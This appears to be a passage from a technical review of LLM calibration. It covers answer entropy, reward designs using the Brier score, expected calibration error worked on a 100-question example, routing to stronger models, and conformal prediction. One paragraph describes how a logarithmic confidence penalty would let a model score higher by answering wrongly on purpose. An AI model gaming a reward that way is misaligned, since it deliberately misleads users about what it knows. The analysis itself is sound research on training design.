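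When the solve rate is near zero, the identity $H = h(p) + (1-p)W$ reduces to $H \approx W$, so answer entropy is almost entirely the spread of the wrong answers. Where training lowered entropy but left the solve rate near zero, the wrong answers must have become more alike. Those questions moved from the bottom right of the map towards the bottom left, from uncertain guesses towards overconfident errors. The paper reports that answers to hard questions often concentrated on wrong ones in this way, but its averages don't show how many questions were affected.

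Narrowing can also remove right answers that used to turn up occasionally. Wu, Xuan and colleagues counted the questions that a model solved at least once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. The first version of the ProRL-trained model solved 36 questions that the original model had not, but no longer solved 163 that the original had. Both solved 2,400 others. Larger models lost far fewer questions, and one with 14 billion parameters lost 23 and gained 8. A right answer that appears once in several thousand attempts is of little use to someone who asks only once, and some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

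Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

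Damani and colleagues found that the effect of ordinary training on calibration depended on which questions they tested. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary evidence removed, and asked it to state its confidence. Ordinary training reduced its calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but increased it from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets.

The difference comes from accuracy, which rose from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA but barely changed on the other datasets. In both cases, the trained model's calibration error almost exactly equals its error rate, so it must have reported close to 100% confidence on nearly everything. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying errors, even where the calibration error had fallen.

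Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that this kind of training forces a model to put all its probability on one correct response. This doesn't follow when a problem has several correct responses, because any mixture of them earns the same full reward as one alone. Collapsing onto a single response is only one of the ways to earn full reward, so the narrowing must also depend on how training maximizes the reward.

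### Rewarding calibrated confidence

One remedy is to make confidence part of the reward. Damani and colleagues had the model report a confidence $q$ with each answer and used the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. A better answer always earns more, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving an answer it knows is wrong.

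A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. An answer with a 10% chance of being right would earn about −0.23 on average, even with perfectly calibrated confidence. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn zero, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose than by making an honest guess.

The table compares the original model, ordinary training and training with the Brier penalty. The last three columns are averages over the six other datasets.

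| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other calibration error | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. The improvement carried over only partly to other datasets, where the calibration error was 0.21, which is still large. On maths problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.26 with ordinary training. A version with some preliminary fine-tuning had the best calibration of all the methods tested, but its accuracy on unrelated datasets fell significantly.

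Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on AIME 2024, where the Brier penalty and another combined method both improved calibration but lowered accuracy compared with ordinary training. They argue that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident. More confident responses tend to be right more often, so training for accuracy favours them, while training for calibration favours less confident ones. This doesn't contradict the $p^2$ result, which concerns the best possible policy and not how training reaches it.

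Their solution rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. The confidence target combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers among all attempts at the same problem. That share estimates the solve rate, so the model learns to state roughly how high its dot is on the difficulty map. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model.

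Several other methods appeared in the autumn of 2026. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses models that almost always state the same high confidence, so they rarely try lower values during training. It first fine-tunes them on confidence levels derived from their own repeated samples, and reports better calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence directly from the model instead of having it write a number, which removes a source of randomness from training. It reports gains in accuracy and calibration on maths and code. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the Brier score to confidence stated both during the reasoning and with the answer.

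These methods train a model's reported confidence, which can differ from how often it repeats an answer. A model could give the same wrong answer in all 40 samples and report 30% confidence each time. Answer entropy would be zero and the dot would sit in the bottom left corner, but the user would still have the low reported confidence as a warning. Researchers would have to report stated confidence separately for self-consistent errors to find out whether calibrated training produces such warnings, because a low average calibration error can hide a small group of confident mistakes.

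## A worked diagnosis of calibration from the map

A calibration test compares a model's majority share with how often its most common answer is right. The difficulty map helps find the questions that cause any mismatch and shows whether rewording changes the model's answers to them.

### The procedure

1. Choose questions with a reliable answer key and have a model write several paraphrases of each. Have a model reject any paraphrase that doesn't ask the same question. The instructions that Bao and colleagues wrote for this check also rule out paraphrases that add a hint, reveal the answer or change the order of events where order matters. A person should solve some of the paraphrases without seeing the originals.
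2. Set the thresholds for each label before sampling any answers, so that the results can't influence them.
3. Sample 40 answers to the original question, 40 more to the same wording as a control, and 40 to each paraphrase, all at the same temperature. With three paraphrases, this takes 200 answers per question.
4. For each batch of 40, calculate the solve rate and answer entropy, along with the majority share and the share of the most common wrong answer.
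5. Label each question by where its dot lies, and each arrow by where it ends. Treat a change as an effect of rewording only if it is larger than nearly all the changes between the two batches of the original.
6. Group the questions by majority share and check how often the majority answer is right in each group.

For step 2, one reasonable choice is to call a question an overconfident error if a single wrong answer makes up at least 80% of the samples, and an uncertain guess if the solve rate is below 50% and no answer makes up more than 40%. With 40 samples, entropy is always below 0.92 nats in the first case and above 1.05 in the second, so a cut-off of 1 nat also separates them. Questions that fit neither case stay unlabelled.

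You can also use the control batch to avoid overestimating the majority share. The share comes out too high if you use the same samples to pick the answer and measure its share, because the leading answer often leads partly by luck. If a model guesses evenly among four options, the leading option gets about 33% of 40 samples on average, although its true share is 25%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this by picking the answer with half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. Here, you can pick the answer with the first batch of the original question and measure its share in the control batch.

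### Expected calibration error on 100 questions

Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up step 6 in one number. We divide the range of confidence into bins, often ten of equal width. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ questions, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

where $\text{conf}_b$ is the average confidence in the bin and $\text{acc}_b$ is the accuracy. Here confidence is the majority share, and accuracy is the fraction of questions on which the majority answer is right, which isn't the same as the solve rate.

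Suppose the procedure gives these results for the original wordings of 100 questions:

| Questions | Majority share | Majority answer right | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 60 | Top left |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | Bottom left |
| 20 | 0.30 | 6 | Lower right |

The first two groups fall in the same bin. Of its 80 questions, 60 are right, so accuracy is 0.75, confidence is 0.95 and the gap is 0.20. The last group has an accuracy of 6/20 = 0.30, which matches its confidence exactly. The calibration error is therefore

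$$0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.16$$

The model's uncertain guesses are perfectly calibrated, so all the calibration error comes from the bin that contains the 20 overconfident errors.

Now suppose we pool the answers over several wordings of each question, and 10 of the 20 overconfident errors fall to a share of 0.50. This could happen if the model repeated its mistake on two of four wordings and gave various other answers to the rest. The wrong answer still leads, so accuracy doesn't change. The top bin now has 70 questions, of which 60 are right, and the 10 that moved have a bin to themselves:

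$$0.7 \times \left(0.95 - \tfrac{60}{70}\right) + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.065 + 0.05 = 0.115$$

The AUROC of majority share also rises, from 0.66 to 0.79, because 10 wrong answers now have a lower majority share than the 60 confident right ones.

The other 10 errors don't move, because the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording about 95% of the time. Neither entropy nor rewording exposes them, so finding them requires an answer key or some other outside check.

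We could also remove the calibration error without rewording anything, by reporting 0.75 whenever the original majority share was 0.95, but the AUROC would still be 0.66.

### How binning and rejection change the result

In the example, pooling leaves the right answers at 0.95, but rewording may lower their share too. Suppose it falls to 0.85 and everything else stays the same. The 60 right answers then have a bin to themselves, with a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 1. The 10 errors that didn't move have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0. The calibration error becomes

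$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.235$$

This calibration error is more than twice the earlier 0.115, although confidence in the right answers fell by only 10 points. In the earlier calculation, the right answers were slightly underconfident and the wrong ones very overconfident, and these errors partly cancelled inside one bin. With five bins instead of ten, the two groups would share a bin again and the calibration error would be only 0.055. Anyone who reports a calibration error should therefore give the number of bins.

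Refusing to answer can also make calibration look better. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes pooling methods that require a minimum agreement between wordings. If the wordings agree too little, the method gives no answer and the question counts as having zero calibration error. Applied to the 10 errors that fell to 0.50, this rule would cut the calibration error from 0.115 to 0.065. Withholding those answers is useful, but a report should give the number withheld along with the calibration error.

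### Overconfidence and underconfidence in real models

A model can have a low calibration error and still be bad at the task. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked older models to sort scientific statements into four types, such as causal and correlational. They took each model's confidence from its probabilities for the four options, not from repeated samples. Pythia-1.4B was mostly making uncertain guesses. It was right 24.8% of the time, about chance, and its entropy averaged 1.34 nats out of a possible 1.39, yet its calibration error was only 0.07. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right more often, at 32.8%, but it was mostly making overconfident errors, with an average entropy of 0.29 nats and a calibration error of 0.49.

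Newer models can be badly overconfident as well. Wang, Xiao and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question from five commercial models. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's majority answer made up 83.5% of the 50 on average but was right 48.2% of the time. The calibration error was 0.353, the same as the gap between those two figures, which can happen only if hardly any bin is underconfident. GPT-5.4 was less accurate, at 33.6%, but had a lower calibration error, at 0.198.

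Some of these confident errors are easy to reproduce. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), four of the nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and two of the eight from a Claude Sonnet model appeared again in all three further samples. Three samples are a weak test, since an answer that a model gives 80% of the time will appear in all three only about half the time.

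The same paper tested confidence scores that the models stated themselves. Changing only the prompt that asked for the score moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Using stated confidence therefore requires fixing the prompt as well as the threshold.

Models can also be underconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues compared majority share with accuracy in more than 650 tests. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, but underconfident when they reasoned through maths problems first. On GSM8K, for example, the majority answer was almost always right but often had only a narrow lead. Models with further training were often overconfident.

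Nakkiran and colleagues suggest a reason. If a base model has a majority share of 70% on questions where it is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its leading answers would improve its text predictions. Pretraining should remove such mismatches, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It usually can't tell when it has to work through the problem first, and reinforcement learning doesn't reward accurate text prediction.

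The size of a calibration error doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A model whose majority answer is always correct, with a majority share of 0.60 on every question, has a calibration error of 0.40. The model in the 100-question example has an error of only 0.16, yet its majority answer is wrong on 34 questions.

### What the map adds to a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots accuracy against confidence, so it shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In the example, though, it would average all 80 questions into one point, at a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75. The map separates the 60 questions at the top left from the 20 at the bottom left. Its arrows show which of the 20 respond to rewording, which matters because each pattern suggests a different remedy.

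| Pattern | Diagnosis | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer dominates on every wording | Overconfident error that rewording doesn't fix | Look up the answer, run a calculation or ask a different model |
| One wrong answer dominates on some wordings only | Overconfident error that depends on wording | Pool the wordings, and withhold the answer if they disagree |
| Low solve rate and scattered answers | Uncertain guess | Withhold the answer or pass the question to a stronger model |
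| Middling solve rate, but the right answer leads | Underconfidence | Take a vote and report a higher confidence |

These diagnoses need an answer key, but they can still help with new questions. In the example, after pooling, 60 of the 70 answers with a share of 0.95 are right. The model's developers can't tell which new answers of this kind are wrong, but they can report a confidence of about 86% instead of 95%. With 70 questions, that estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and it applies only to similar questions.

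Answers can scatter because a question has several right answers, which is worth checking before calling them uncertain. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Six of 18 responses named acetaminophen and 12 named ibuprofen. Both are correct, so the solve rate is 100%, but the majority share is only 67% and the entropy is 0.64 nats. The map's triangular shape depends on each question having one right answer, so a question with many right answers could appear in the normally empty top right corner. The paper's remedy is to add up the confidence in the sampled answers instead of using only the confidence in the leading one.

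Developers can also try to change the model. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a training reward meant to make agreement between samples track correctness. If this worked on overconfident errors, they would move right on the map even when the model still didn't know the answer, and entropy could help detect them.

### What counts as a difficult question

A low solve rate means a question is difficult for the model being tested, though other models or people may find it easy. Bao and colleagues instead define difficulty as the share of other models that get a question wrong, and they ask whether one model's uncertainty can predict it.

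Eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters answered 500 problems from each of two sets of competition maths, E2H-AMC and HARP. The researchers measured several signs of uncertainty in one model at a time and correlated them with how difficult the problems were for the other seven. For disagreement across rewordings, the model answered seven versions of each problem, and the researchers counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers differed. For semantic entropy, it answered the original wording seven times. The table shows the average rank correlations, first for all problems and then for those that the model itself answered correctly.

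| Sign of uncertainty | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, correct only | HARP, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

The last two columns show that the correlations remain when the model is right, so disagreement doesn't predict difficulty only by detecting the model's own errors. A right answer that changes with the wording is a sign that other models may struggle with the problem. The correlations were much weaker among problems the model got wrong, averaging 0.18 for disagreement across rewordings and 0.14 for semantic entropy.

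Rewording did slightly better than repeated sampling, but part of its lead may come from missing answers, which always count as disagreement. On one HARP problem, Qwen3-8B answered A three times, E twice, and gave no readable answer twice. Its disagreement score was 0.81, but would have been 0.60 without the missing answers. Models may well run out of space more often on difficult problems, which would strengthen the correlation. The seven versions, one of them in Chinese, also varied more than ordinary paraphrases.

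Difficulty for models is also only loosely related to difficulty for people. The share of models that failed correlated with human difficulty ratings at 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP.

Of the eight models, only Qwen3-8B got the $\sqrt{x+2} = 2$ problem wrong, so its answer doesn't show that the problem is difficult.

### Passing questions to a stronger model

One use for these signals is deciding which questions to pass to a stronger model. The hardest questions aren't always the best choice, because the stronger model may fail them too. On the hardest group of E2H-AMC problems, GPT-5.4 scored 33% and two small models averaged 0%. The gain was larger on the next hardest group, where GPT-5.4 scored 69% and the small models averaged 23%. On the easiest group, GPT-5.4 scored 94%, slightly below the small models' 100%.

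Bao and colleagues therefore tried sending GPT-5.5 only the questions with a middling level of agreement. They chose lower and upper limits for agreement using 30 questions from each of four datasets, then tested those limits on another 70 from each. The table compares this rule with the best alternative when the target was to send 10% or 20% of questions.

| Small model and target | Middling agreement | Best alternative |
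|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 10% | 81.1% | 80.8% (random choice) |
| Qwen3-8B, 20% | 82.1% | 81.9% (random choice) |
| Phi-4, 10% | 71.1% | 70.4% (solution length) |
| Phi-4, 20% | 76.4% | 72.1% (random choice) |

With 280 test questions, the two gains for Qwen3-8B amount to about one question each. The last gain for Phi-4 is more promising, at about 12 questions. But random choice was the best alternative in three of the four comparisons, so the other signals did poorly too.

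This experiment also kept the wording of each question the same and varied the instruction before it, for example by asking the model to read carefully or check its reasoning. It therefore tests whether sensitivity to instructions can guide these decisions, and sensitivity to paraphrases might work better or worse.

When the model gives the same wrong answer every time, its agreement is 100%, so the rule leaves the question with that model unless the upper limit is also 100%.

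### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold to limit the error rate. It returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set suggests confidence if it has only one answer and doubt if it has more.

The method starts with labelled questions that the model hasn't trained on. Every option gets a score for how unlikely the model finds it, such as 1 minus its probability, and we record the score of the right answer to each question. With $n$ questions and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, when we sort them from lowest to highest. For 99 questions and a 90% target, that is the 90th score. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. If $Y$ is the right answer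 and $C(X)$ is the set for question $X$, then

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) averages each option's score over six paraphrases. The probabilities come from a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The method works with any score, so someone without access to the hidden states could use each answer's share of the samples instead.

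The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Drawing both at random from the same source satisfies this assumption. If users then reword the new questions, the guarantee also requires what the paper calls distributional closedness: paraphrasing a reworded question must produce the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasing can easily break this assumption. For example, if a paraphrase leaves out that each person gets two cupcakes, paraphrasing it again is unlikely to restore that detail.

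Xin and colleagues tested this case with Qwen3-8B by setting the threshold on original questions and applying it to reworded ones. The target was 90%, but in a check over three random seeds, the sets contained the right answer only 85.5% of the time on MMLU and 87.6% on a set of dialogues. On three other datasets the figure was between 89.1% and 93.1%. The paper's main test on MMLU gave 92.1%, so the shortfall depends on the set-up. The researchers also prove that if the paraphrase distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average in total variation distance, then $m$ paraphrases can change the success rate by at most $m\varepsilon$. With six paraphrases, a difference of 0.01 could lower the success rate by up to 6 percentage points.

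Most of the benefit came from the classifier, not the paraphrases. On reworded test questions, the classifier reduced the average set from 2.89 options to 1.37 without using any paraphrases. Averaging over six paraphrases, with a classifier also trained on paraphrases, reduced it only from 1.36 to 1.33. This averaging also made the sets more stable, with 16% fewer options entering or leaving when a question was reworded. Without a classifier, averaging the model's own probabilities over paraphrases made the sets less stable and lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 86.1%. The full method was 23 to 83 times slower than running the model once, mostly because it had to write the paraphrases.

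Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average over questions. A 90% target allows one set in ten to miss the right answer, and overconfident errors can make up most of those misses.

If there are too many overconfident errors, the sets have to become very large. In the original 100-question example, the right answer makes up at most 5% of the samples on 20 questions. For 90% of the sets to contain the right answer, they must include it on at least half of those 20, so the threshold has to let in answers with a share of 5% or less. On the uncertain guesses, the same threshold would let in nearly every answer that appeared more than once. If the right answer to a free-text question never appears in the samples, no set built from those samples can contain it.
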